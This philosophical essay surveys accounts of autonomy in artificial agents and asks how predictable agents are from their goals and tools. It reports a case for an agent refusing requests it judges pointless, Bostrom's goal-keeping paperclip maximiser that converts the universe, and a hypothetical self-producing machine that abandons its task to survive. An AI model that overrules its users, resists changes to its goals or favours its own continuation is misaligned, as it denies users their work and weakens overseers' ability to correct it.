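# Autonomy in artificial agents and predictability under given goals and tools

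## What does it mean to call an artificial agent autonomous?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners and the newer programs, built on large language models, that browse the web, write software or buy things on a person's behalf. People call many of these systems autonomous, but for different reasons. Some mean that the system runs with nobody watching, others that it works out its own way of doing a job, and a few that it has its own aims. People who rely on such a system also have a practical interest in how well they can predict its behaviour from its instructions, goal and tools. In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1993) remarked that people commonly associate autonomy with unpredictability, though she denied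 that deterministic systems must be predictable. Whether the association holds depends on what one means by autonomy.

### The agent and its loop

The widest definition of an agent in common use comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* (1995), which counts anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Slides drawn from the same book, *Intelligent agents* (Russell, Norvig and Roli), list both humans and thermostats as agents. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing, because Russell and Norvig meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to sort the world into agents and non-agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter idea, that an agent would change how it acts if it were aware that its decisions affected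 the world differently.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition of an agent for the current generation of systems. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which stresses that the language model directs its own processes and tool use. Both companies make a kind of autonomy part of the definition, but OpenAI's wording concerns the absence of supervision, while Anthropic's concerns control over method.

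Suppose a user asks an artificial agent to book a train to Leeds for under £80. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes a text and produces a likely continuation of it. A tool is a program, account or device through which an agent can get information or change something. This agent has one tool that searches timetables and fares, one that reads the user's calendar, and one that pays with the user's card.

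A model on its own can only produce text. Other software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The software gives the model the user's instruction, a description of each tool and a record of everything so far. The model may output a request to use a tool, for example to look up Thursday in the calendar. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again on the longer text. The calendar shows a meeting in Leeds at eleven, so the model next outputs a request to search for morning trains. The search returns a fast train at £94 and a slower one at £71, and the model then outputs a request to pay £71. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool request. Apart from using a language model to choose actions, this is much the same design as Russell and Norvig's skeleton agent of 1995, which updates its memory with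 the latest percept, chooses an action, records the action in memory and returns it.

The instruction is the sentence that the user typed. The goal is the result that the agent's behaviour tends towards, and it may differ from the instruction. The user gave no date, did not mention the meeting and did not say whether the ticket must be refundable, so the agent has to settle these points by checking the calendar, asking or guessing. An agent whose behaviour tends towards the lowest possible fare might buy a ticket to Leeds for under £80 on the last train of the evening, which is no use for a meeting at eleven. The goal does not have to appear anywhere in the program. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, an observer applies a performance measure from outside, and an agent can do well on it without explicitly representing it, as a calculator's square-root function does.

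A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does next from what it has observed. Russell and colleagues write it as a function f: P* → A, where P* is the set of possible histories of percepts and A is the set of actions. Language models often choose with some randomness, so a better notation for the booking agent is π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h, where h includes the instruction and every tool result so far. In principle, one could write out a policy as a table by trying every history and recording the response, several times each if the agent uses randomness. But Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for even a chess-playing agent would have about 35^100 entries. So people don't have the booking agent's policy as a table, only the program that computes it.

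*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intended action, from autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without the user. In the paper's example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has little agency and a good deal of autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Removing the booking agent's payment tool would reduce its agency, while requiring it to ask before paying would reduce its autonomy. Usage varies, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats autonomy as one of four properties that make up agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Separate terms are still useful because a person can limit what an agent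 might do either by restricting its capabilities or by requiring the user's involvement.

### Working without supervision

Feng and colleagues adapt the common definition of autonomy from robotics, where it means the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and used them to define autonomy as the ability to perceive, learn, plan and carry out a task with little or no human intervention. In their example, a system that only generates text can draft a travel itinerary, whereas an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other commitments.

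This sense of autonomy has the advantage of being observable. An auditor can count the points at which the booking agent needs a person's approval, and a developer can add or remove them. Feng and colleagues accordingly treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grade it in five levels according to the user's role. But the count can mislead. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reserve "full autonomy" for systems that both make and carry out decisions without human approval, and they warn that people assigned to approve an AI's suggestions may end up rubber-stamping them. If a user approves every purchase without looking, the agent is still nominally supervised, but it has become more independent of supervision without any change to its design.

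A thermostat also operates for years without human intervention. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that some philosophers complain that engineers' usage blurs autonomy with automaticity, although it doubts that there is an absolute boundary between the two. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* explains the difference in usage historically: roboticists came to use the word for performing tasks independently, while philosophers kept it for the capacity to choose one's own goals, so the two groups cannot straightforwardly argue about whether a robot is autonomous.

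In a footnote, Russell and Norvig acknowledge the engineers' sense, in which "autonomous" has come to mean something like "not under the immediate control of a human", as with autonomous land vehicles, but they intend something stronger. For them, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer put in, determines its behaviour. If a manufacturer knew that a clock's owner was going to fly from California to Australia and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would show the correct time in Australia, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

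Russell and Norvig care about autonomy because an agent that relies on built-in assumptions fails when those assumptions stop holding. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If somebody removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Russell and Norvig do not ask for complete autonomy from the start, since an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random. They recommend giving the agent some initial knowledge and an ability to learn, much as evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive long enough to learn.

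Operating without human intervention and learning are different properties, since a thermostat runs unattended but learns nothing. The literature does not consistently separate them. Raji and Bashir observe that many of the authors they reviewed use Russell and Norvig's account, in which a system lacks autonomy if it relies on its designer's prior knowledge. The definition they tabulate from the same papers combines the two properties by including learning among the things a system does with little or no human intervention.

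Russell and Norvig's definition is also harder to apply to a language model than to a clock. The model learned what it knows about railways from training on text, but a developer chose the text and the training method, and the training took place before the user made any request. That training could count as the agent's own experience or as the designer's way of building in knowledge, and the 1995 definition does not settle which. The definition is easier to apply within a single task. The booking agent searches for morning trains because the calendar showed a morning meeting, so its behavior does depend on its percepts. But it may keep no memory between tasks, in which case it starts each booking with no knowledge of the user from earlier ones.

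### Autonomous from whom, and for what

Engineers call an agent autonomous when it is free of a supervisor, and Russell and Norvig when it is free of its designer. The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is always a relation between the agent and something else. In a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) said that X is autonomous from Y, though perhaps not from Z, in a given context, though perhaps not in another, and with respect to realising a given goal or performing a given action. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, also include the resources that the goal requires. An agent that lacks autonomy from something, for a certain resource and goal, depends on it.

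On this account, the question "Is the booking agent autonomous?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify from whom and in what respect. The agent is autonomous from the user in choosing a train, but it depends on the rail company's website for the fares. It is also autonomous from the user in paying, until the bank sends a security code to the user's phone. The agent then needs the user in order to pay, though nothing inside it has changed. One can also ask whether an agent is autonomous from its physical environment. Castelfranchi holds that a truly goal-directed system acts if a stimulus shows that its goal is unmet and otherwise does nothing, rather than simply reacting to the stimulus. He counts set-points among internal goals, which would give even a thermostat a small degree of this kind of autonomy. At 17 degrees, a thermostat switches the boiler on if it is set to 19 and leaves it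 off if it is set to 15.

Within the relational account, Castelfranchi distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent has executive autonomy if it is free to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. It has motivational autonomy, which he regards as the complete form, if it has goals of its own. The booking agent has a fair amount of executive autonomy, since nobody told it to look at the calendar before searching for trains, or to prefer the £71 fare to one at £78. It also arrives at intermediate goals that the user never mentioned, such as finding out when the meeting starts, but those serve the journey to Leeds, and it would drop them if the user cancelled the trip.

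It is less obvious what makes a goal an agent's own, since people also spend much of their time on goals that come from others. Castelfranchi deals with this by asking how the agent came to have the goal. Evolution or a designer may have given it, the agent may have learned it or discovered it by reasoning about means, or the agent may have adopted it from someone else. An agent adopts a goal when it takes the goal on because it believes someone else has it, and it needs some motive to do so. Orders and norms are also adopted, because the agent could disobey them. A human assistant who books the Leeds train has adopted the user's goal for reasons such as a salary or a liking for the boss. If someone writes a goal into a system from outside and leaves it no real choice, Castelfranchi counts the goal as imposed rather than adopted. It is open to argument which of these descriptions fits a language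 model following an instruction.

In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe go further and make the generation of goals the defining feature. They contrast two conceptions in the research on software agents. The first measures autonomy by how far an agent can achieve its goals without help. The second, which they prefer, treats autonomy as the ability to generate goals, which in theory an agent either has or lacks. On the second view, relying on help does not reduce autonomy, so a person who needs a train driver to get to Leeds is no less autonomous in choosing to go. Luck and colleagues concede that the first conception is more convenient in practice, because independence comes in measurable degrees. Kant's sense of the word is more demanding still, since it requires the agent to give itself the principles on which it acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each moral agent,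 in his account, as a lawgiver among other lawgivers.

Recent legal writing draws Castelfranchi's distinction under other names. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which in their view only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. Their solution autonomy is executive autonomy, in which the user sets the goal and the AI determines the means and adapts them as its information changes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)*, an experimental study of how people assign causal responsibility, likewise counts generating goals and generating means as parts of an agent's self-direction, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

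*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) disagrees that the source of an agent's goals matters. It defines an agent as autonomous when no one retains authority over its behaviour. An agent that another agent built and released would be autonomous from its first step, even though its maker supplied all its goals. Legal ownership and the power to shut a system down do not by themselves amount to authority over what it does. On this view, the booking agent is not autonomous while the user has a say in its conduct. It would become autonomous if the user gave up all authority over it and left it running, even though its policy would not change. The definition is therefore useful for working out who is in charge of an agent, but of little use for describing what sort of system it is.

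### Boden's three dimensions

Boden instead looked inside the system. She began with two conflicting intuitions. The first is that an agent loses autonomy to the extent that its environment determines what it does. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had explained an ant's erratic path as a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it, and people do not like to think of themselves that way. The second intuition came from researchers who built insect-like robots without detailed internal plans. They saw older robots as puppets because those robots carried out programs that somebody had written in advance. Boden reconciled the two intuitions by proposing that autonomy has three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

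The first is how indirectly the system responds to its environment. A direct response depends only on the present state of the world, while an indirect one also depends on internal mechanisms that the system's past has helped to shape. Two systems with different histories will therefore react differently to the same scene.

The second dimension is self-generated control. Boden asks whether the behaviour emerged from self-organising processes or whether a designer deliberately specified it in advance. Her example is a simulation of flocking birds. Each bird keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches its speed to that of its neighbours and moves towards the middle of the birds around it. No rule mentions a flock, but the birds form one that parts around an obstacle and closes up on the far side. In a related experiment, researchers evolved simulated robots with both eyes and whiskers.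 When the task did not require whiskers, the neural units that had served them could come to serve the eyes, an arrangement that was not in the initial network.

Boden's remaining dimension is how far a system can reflect on its own directing mechanisms and selectively modify them, in the light of its general interests or the problem at hand. She concedes that ants and the robots modelled on them don't help to explain this ability. The most useful work she found was in classical AI, which uses planning at several levels, because deliberate self-control involves one level of a system assessing another. In her summary, an individual is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from self-generated inner mechanisms that respond well to the specific situation and can be changed in the light of wider concerns.

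### A thermostat, a booking agent and a human assistant

The accounts so far lead to different verdicts on the same three cases. The first is a thermostat set to 19 degrees. The second is the booking agent, which may pay without asking and has no memory between tasks. The third is a human assistant with the same errand, who must show the boss the chosen ticket before buying it. The scores below are rough judgements that depend on those details.

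| Sense of autonomy | Thermostat | Booking agent | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from supervision | High: runs for years untouched | Fairly high: one instruction, then no approvals | Lower: needs approval to buy |
| Reliance on own learning | None | Some: uses what it finds during the task | High |
| Executive autonomy | Almost none: boiler on or off | High, within three tools | High, up to the purchase |
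| Motivational autonomy | None | None evident, though disputable | High |
| Indirect response | Very low: current temperature against a set-point | Moderate: the record of the task so far | High |
| Self-generated control | None | Moderate: training produced it, under a developer's direction | High |
| Control open to reflection and change | None | Moderate: can revise its plan, not the trained model | High |

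The thermostat ranks first for independence from supervision and last, or joint last, for everything else. The human assistant ranks last for independence from supervision and first for everything else except executive autonomy, where the order of assistant and booking agent depends on what one counts. The assistant has more means available, since she can telephone the station or ask a colleague, while the agent has fewer but nobody vets its choice among them. The booking agent ranks in the middle on most rows, but ties with the thermostat on motivational autonomy. On the retained-authority view, none of the three is autonomous on the job, because the householder, the user and the boss can still direct them.

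Small changes to the set-up affect some scores but not others. If the developer makes the booking agent ask before it pays, its independence from supervision falls to about the assistant's level, but its capacity to learn or to revise a plan stays the same. If the developer instead gives it a lasting memory of past trips, it will learn more from its own experience and respond less directly to its current situation, but people will check its work as often as before. The boss can raise the assistant's independence just by telling her to go ahead and buy the ticket.

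The least certain entry in the table is the booking agent's lack of motivational autonomy. A thermostat has one set-point, which a person dials in, but a language model has dispositions from its training that no user chose, perhaps a tendency to be cautious or to finish what it has started. Whether such dispositions could amount to the model's own goals depends on what else one thinks a goal requires.

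## Can an artificial agent set its own ends?

An observer who knows that the booking agent aims to get its user to Leeds for under £80 can predict that it will buy the £71 ticket rather than the £94 one. This prediction takes the goal as given, which is reasonable if the agent has only executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to someone else's goal. But if the agent could replace or reinterpret its goal, the observer would first have to predict what it will aim at. Several philosophical accounts hold that a fully autonomous agent has some such power over its ends. They differ on what this power is, and so on whether a machine could have it.

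### Self-legislation

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and Kant used it almost literally. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he called a will autonomous if it gives itself the law on which it acts, and heteronomous if it takes its law from something else, such as a desire. For Kant, a principle qualifies as a law only if the agent could will that everyone act on it, so an autonomous agent cannot simply do as it pleases. His example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price. If the shopkeeper does so only because cheating would drive customers away, his honesty depends on his wish for profit and may end when cheating becomes safe. A shopkeeper who is honest on principle would go on charging the fair price.

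An observer who knows that the principled shopkeeper wants to make money can predict only part of what he will do, because he pursues profit on conditions that he sets himself. But an observer who also knows his principle may predict his prices better than a cheat's, since an honest shopkeeper's prices don't depend on whether anyone is checking. Kant thought that self-legislation was compatible with predictability in principle. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he claimed that with complete insight into a person's character and circumstances, we could calculate that person's future conduct as reliably as an eclipse, and that the person would still be free.

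Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think that machines may never have the freedom that Kant's account requires. They argue for a more modest ability, to respond to reasons for and against an end. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook on agents, proposed that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want and try to find out. Wright and Sparks object that people sometimes want things that aren't worth doing, and that a machine which efficiently serves a pointless wish isn't really intelligent. If a user told the booking agent to buy forty refundable tickets just to keep a carriage empty, an agent of the kind they favour might refuse. To predict the refusal, an observer would need to know what the agent treats as a reason, as well as what the user asked for. A defender of Russell could reply that people disagree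 about which ends are worthwhile, and that a machine which judges for itself might overrule its user when the user is right.

### Endorsing one's own desires

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an account without Kant's moral test, and later writers took it up as a theory of autonomy. People have desires about the world, such as a desire to smoke, and desires about those desires, such as a wish to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants a different desire to govern what he does, so when the craving wins, he acts against his own will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has the same craving but no preference about which of his desires moves him. On this hierarchical account, people act autonomously when they act on desires that they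 endorse on reflection.

On this view, the origin of a desire doesn't matter. A goal given by a developer would become the machine's own if the machine assessed and endorsed it. The booking agent probably resembles the wanton. Its language model might well produce a sentence in favour of cheap train travel if asked, but this would count as endorsement only if the process that produced the sentence could also change what the agent pursues.

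The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. If the craving needs an endorsement to count as the addict's own, it is unclear why the endorsement doesn't need one too. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves to a desire so decisively that the question of a further endorsement doesn't arise. This answer seems weaker for machines than for people, because a developer might train an agent both to seek low fares and to approve of seeking them. The agent would pass Frankfurt's test even though the developer had chosen both.

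In his handbook chapter *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. He admits that this raises hard questions about what makes a plan the agent's own and whether planning a life requires consciousness. But he suggests that science may make progress on them, and cites neuroscientific work according to which the brain acquires new values and desires through Bayesian inference (updating probabilities on evidence), a method AI researchers also use. I doubt the method is enough by itself.

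An agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the 8.15 train is to be late, but not to decide whether to care about punctuality, unless something already connects the evidence to what is worth wanting.

To predict what an agent of Frankfurt's kind will do, an observer has to know what it desires, which of those desires it endorses, and which it usually acts on. The unwilling addict's craving is a good guide to his behaviour as long as he keeps giving in to it. A desire that the agent endorses is likely to be a steadier goal, because the agent has no internal motive to get rid of it.

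### Must a truly autonomous machine act ethically?

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, develop Kant's idea into an argument about machines. They think that people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence. A care robot that is merely independent might cook its owner's cat for dinner, since it finds its own means to the goal. A truly autonomous robot would not, and their argument for this has four steps:

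1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than necessary conditions for the coherence of reasons.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The first step relies on the idea that an action has two explanations. Only chemistry and biology explain a mosquito's bite or a person's hiccup. But if the person holds her breath to stop the hiccups, one can explain her behaviour either by events in her nervous system or by her reasoning that the trick might work. Her reasons don't have to be good, only coherent enough to explain what she did.

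Hooker and Kim get from coherence to ethics by claiming that reasons are universal, so that if they justify an action for one agent, they justify it for any agent to whom they apply. Their generalization principle therefore requires an agent to be able to believe, rationally, that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everybody did so, nobody would believe the lies. The office workers who lied to the Nazi police to protect Anne Frank pass it, because they lied to avoid giving her away, and lying would still achieve that if everyone did it. The booking agent would fail if it claimed a student discount for a user who was not a student. If everyone who wanted a cheaper fare did the same, the railway would check every claim or withdraw the discount.

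The third step has several weak points. One is that the result depends on how one describes the agent's reasons. In Hooker and Kim's example, the designer of a self-driving ambulance writes many narrow rules, each requiring the siren for a non-emergency journey between two particular places at a particular hour. Each rule applies so rarely that other drivers would still give way if every ambulance followed it, so each rule passes. Yet the rules together amount to using the siren whenever it saves time, and if all ambulances did that, drivers would ignore them. Hooker and Kim reply that one must test the real reason, here moving patients faster, in its full generality. That works when a designer has a reason in mind, but they concede that it would be hard to apply to a neural network that had learned when to use the siren. They regard the network's output as a cause of the behaviour, not a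 reason for it.

"Coherent" also seems to change meaning between the second step and the third. In the second, reasons need only fit together well enough to explain an action. A convenient lie meets that standard, since "he lied to get out of the meeting, and counted on people trusting him" explains what he did. In the third, reasons must also still fit together if everybody acts on them. The liar's reasons fail this test, but they still explain the lie. If they didn't, the lie would be mere behaviour, like a hiccup, and it would be hard to see how anyone could blame the liar.

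Some wrongs also pass the generalization test. If everyone with a grudge killed the person they hated, the killings would still achieve their purpose. Hooker and Kim exclude such cases by adding a principle of respect for autonomy, which forbids plans that interfere with another agent's plans, except in cases such as informed consent. They argue that a person who thwarts someone else for certain reasons must accept that others could thwart him for the same reasons, and so decides against his own decisions. But a man in a feud can accept that the other family has just as much reason to ambush him without deciding to let them succeed, so he can still set out to ambush them first.

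Hooker and Kim could respond that they mean explanation in a stricter sense, in which a reason explains an action only if the agent could consistently offer it to anyone as a justification. The conclusion would then follow more easily, but largely because the definition of autonomous action already excludes wrongdoing. They do not claim to have fully proved their theory of action, and they invite readers to judge it by its implications.

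Even if the argument is sound, it gives no assurance about machines that are merely independent. Hooker and Kim would deny that the robot that cooks the cat was truly autonomous, so it is not a counterexample. They say that independent machines can ignore a code of ethics that the law requires programmers to install, and they call for a better concept of autonomy rather than any particular piece of engineering. On their account, a truly autonomous machine would have to give reasons for its actions and work out what would happen if everyone acted on them. An observer who knew that the booking agent met this standard could predict that it would not claim a false student discount, even though doing so would serve its goal. But to establish that the agent met the standard, the observer would already have to know how it handles such cases.

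### Would a rational agent keep its final goal?

A different argument suggests that predictors can safely take a rational agent's goal as given. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that such an agent will not change its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. Totschnig (2020) calls this the finality argument in *Fully Autonomous AI*. It assumes that a rational agent evaluates every option by its current final goal. Changing that goal is one of those options, and it would usually make the current goal less likely to be achieved.

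In the usual formal version, the agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it acts so as to make the expected value of U as high as possible. Suppose it considers adopting a different function, V. Let π_U be the policy that maximises expected U, and π_V the policy it would follow if it adopted V. By definition,

E[U | π_U] ≥ E[U | π_V].

The agent compares the two policies by U, since it does not yet care about V. It therefore never gains by switching and usually loses. Bostrom allows some exceptions, for example when others can inspect an agent's goals and will cooperate only with an agent that has different ones.

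Bostrom illustrates the argument with a machine whose makers give it the goal of producing paper clips. It improves itself until it far surpasses humans, keeps the goal throughout and eventually converts the universe into paper clips. Totschnig points out that the argument also gives reason for hope, because a machine with the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal too. In either case, predictions based on the given goal would become more reliable as the agent became more rational.

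People do change their ultimate aims, as when a political activist gives up the cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution gave humans many competing motives, so the activist never had a single final goal. They also say that if making paper clips forever seems unintelligent to us, that may reflect human sensibilities, which a machine need not share. Totschnig grants both replies some force, but he mainly objects to the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

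Totschnig argues first that the meaning of a goal depends on that understanding. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, he asks whether something shaped like a paper clip is still a paper clip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clip. A machine that decided it was not would stop long before it had converted the universe. Petersen thought that a precise technical specification of the alloy and shape might avoid the problem, but Totschnig disagrees because technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of a metre, for instance, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If a theory turns out to be confused, a goal stated in its terms may need a new interpretation, just as we would need to reinterpret an instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things.

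Here the wording of the goal stays the same while the agent's behaviour changes, so an observer who knew only the wording would predict badly. Bostrom acknowledges that a machine might undergo such upheavals in its worldview. But the objection is stronger against goals that consist of descriptions than against goals that consist of calculations. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) distinguishes a goal in the ordinary sense from a utility function, which measures some quantity. If a program adds one point for each object of a certain weight and shape, a better theory of paper clips does not change the score. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine being so rigid, but she doubts that this proves none could exist.

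Totschnig's second argument, which he considers incontrovertible, is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would adopt only goals that it found valid. Such a machine would understand what goals are, so it would know that a goal gets its force from some value that it serves, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". Totschnig claims that this holds whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

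Totschnig's argument seems to move too quickly from understanding to motivation. A machine might know that philosophers look for a justification behind every goal, agree that making paper clips has none, and carry on making them because nothing in it responds to a lack of justification. Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal allows for this. It is also unclear why the agent would change course if values came from its own will, since its will might already favour paper clips. Totschnig could answer that an agent which sees no reason for what it does is not fully rational, but his opponents define rationality as effectiveness in pursuing a goal, whatever the goal is.

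Dennis challenges the finality argument in a more practical way. An agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, and no model is perfect. Even an agent that would never knowingly alter its utility function might do so by accident, for example by installing an update whose effects it misjudged. Designers may also build agents that do not always pick the action with the highest expected utility, because of limits on time and memory or aversion to risk, and such agents might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately. So an observer should not assume that an agent's goal is fixed merely because the agent is intelligent. But Dennis also doubts that a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. A machine whose only, unchanging goal was the good of humanity might make paper clips for a while, decide that there were enough and move on to something else. An observer who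 thought its goal was to make paper clips would predict its behavior badly.

Each side in this dispute accuses the other of using the wrong model for future machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against attributing human traits to them, while Totschnig thinks his opponents imagine them as enlarged versions of today's programs. Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher at Uppsala writing about Totschnig's article, asks whether projecting the right human self-image onto future AI is even a meaningful aim. Totschnig's contrast with existing systems is also out of date. He wrote in 2020 that they understood only narrow domains, and gave the example of a self-driving car that could learn nothing beyond road traffic. Current language models can discuss phlogiston and the source of value at length. That breadth doesn't show that they would revise their goals, because a model can write a good essay on a value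 without acting on it.

### Whose goals does an artificial system have?

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa agrees that machines can pursue goals and work out intermediate ones, but argues that their higher-level goals belong to people. Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and suggest a helpline. When the evidence is ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. According to Popa, the workings of the software alone cannot explain this caution, which makes sense only because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce, she would explain their reproduction by the scientists' goals too, perhaps a wish to avoid building each generation from scratch.

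Popa accepts that machines can have a minimal kind of agency, rather than concluding that they are just tools. A system has this agency if it is distinct from its environment and acts there by itself according to a goal or norm. An animal can meet these conditions by acting in ways that promote survival and reproduction. A machine can meet them too, but its goal comes from the people who designed and approved it, and any goals it sets for itself are sub-goals of theirs. She argues that leaving those people out of the explanation would distort judgements of responsibility.

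A critic could say that a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. People owe many of their desires to evolution and their parents, and on Frankfurt's account they can make those desires their own by endorsing them. Popa would reply that evolution only looks like a designer, whereas a machine's designers have real purposes. This is a fair reason to ask what the designers intended, but it does not show that a machine could never acquire an aim they did not intend.

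Popa's account is also better suited to judging a machine than to forecasting what it will do. She considers a rover that learns to explore Mars and falls into a hole, and a toy robot that learns to run about and injures a child. In each case, she compares the behaviour with what people wanted and treats the mismatch as a reason to improve the design. But a system's purpose, in this sense, can differ from the result its behaviour tends to produce. In another of Popa's examples, the mental health program wrongly infers that a user has recovered and recommends nothing, and the user falls ill again. An observer who relied on the designers' aims could reasonably have expected the program to err on the side of caution and keep monitoring the user.

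### Autonomy as self-production

Biologists and philosophers of artificial life have looked for a source of goals that doesn't depend on a designer. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it comes to exist as a distinct system. The second idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called the self-production of living things autopoiesis. A cell uses nutrients to build its membrane and internal machinery, which in turn allow it to take in more nutrients. A robot that finds its way around a building for years does not produce itself by doing so. On the strict view that autonomy requires self-production, no existing robot is autonomous, even if it behaves well without supervision.

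In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, Barandiaran explains how self-production could give a system its own norms. A living thing has to keep matter and energy flowing through it or it will fall apart. A process within it has a function if it helps keep the whole going, so whether the process goes well or badly is a fact about the organism, not an observer's judgement. The booking agent has nothing comparable. If it buys the wrong ticket, the user misses a meeting, but the program runs just as well as before.

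Froese and colleagues accept that this account is more precise than the behavioural one, which is so loose that almost any robot satisfies it. But they object that it excludes nearly all artificial agents, and so makes most work on them irrelevant to understanding autonomy. They propose treating behavioural and constitutive autonomy as separate dimensions. Barandiaran gives a biological reason for separating them. Metabolism builds and sustains an animal's nervous system, but does not determine its activity from moment to moment. Researchers can therefore model behaviour on its own by specifying a few variables that the agent must keep within limits, such as its energy level, and seeing how it regulates them. The agent must also be able to reorganise how it responds to its environment, so giving a robot a battery to recharge would not be enough. But the researcher still decides what counts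 as survival in such a model, so Froese and colleagues say that the agent is constitutively autonomous "by definition only".

A further objection is that self-production is not the same as choosing one's ends. A bacterium maintains itself without deciding to. People can also choose ends that conflict with their own survival, as when someone risks death for a cause. Constitutive autonomy might explain how anything comes to matter to an organism, but it leaves out the ability to reconsider what matters, which is central to autonomy for Kant and Frankfurt.

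If someone did build a machine that had to keep producing itself, an observer could no longer treat its assigned task as its only goal. The machine would need to stay in existence to do anything else, and it might abandon the task when the two conflicted. The observer could assume it would tend to do what kept it going, but this would rule out only some of its options. Barandiaran cites the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who argues that the conditions for survival don't fully determine behaviour, and that habits, which sustain themselves once formed, account for much of the rest. Two such machines with the same needs could therefore settle into different ways of meeting them, and an observer would have to study the history of each to predict what it would do.

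## What does it mean to predict an agent from its goals and tools?

Conditional predictability is how well an observer can forecast an agent's behaviour once the observer knows its instructions, goal, tools and situation. Like autonomy on Castelfranchi's account, it is a relation, so the booking agent can be predictable for its developer but not for its user. To measure it, one has to specify who is forecasting, what they know, what they are trying to forecast and how to score the result.

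### The observer and the score

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the role of the observer with six imaginary self-driving cars. All have the same average performance of 62.5%, so a buyer who looked only at the averages would see no difference between them. Car A's performance depends on how winding the road is, so an observer with a map can forecast it with a simple formula. Car B's depends on fog, so the observer would need a weather report instead. Predicting cars C and D requires both the map and the weather report, and for E and F neither seems to help much.

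The paper therefore defines unpredictability relative to a set F of forecasting methods that the observer can afford to use. In simplified notation,

Q = min_{f ∈ F} E[S(f(x), v)],

where x is what the observer knows, v is what happens and S is a penalty for a bad forecast. Q is the average penalty that the best method in the set would incur. In the paper, v measures how good the result is, such as whether the car arrives safely, but the definition works equally well for actions. An engineer with a copy of the booking agent's program could run it a hundred times on a request before making a forecast. A user who has watched it book three trips has fewer methods available, and so may face a higher Q.

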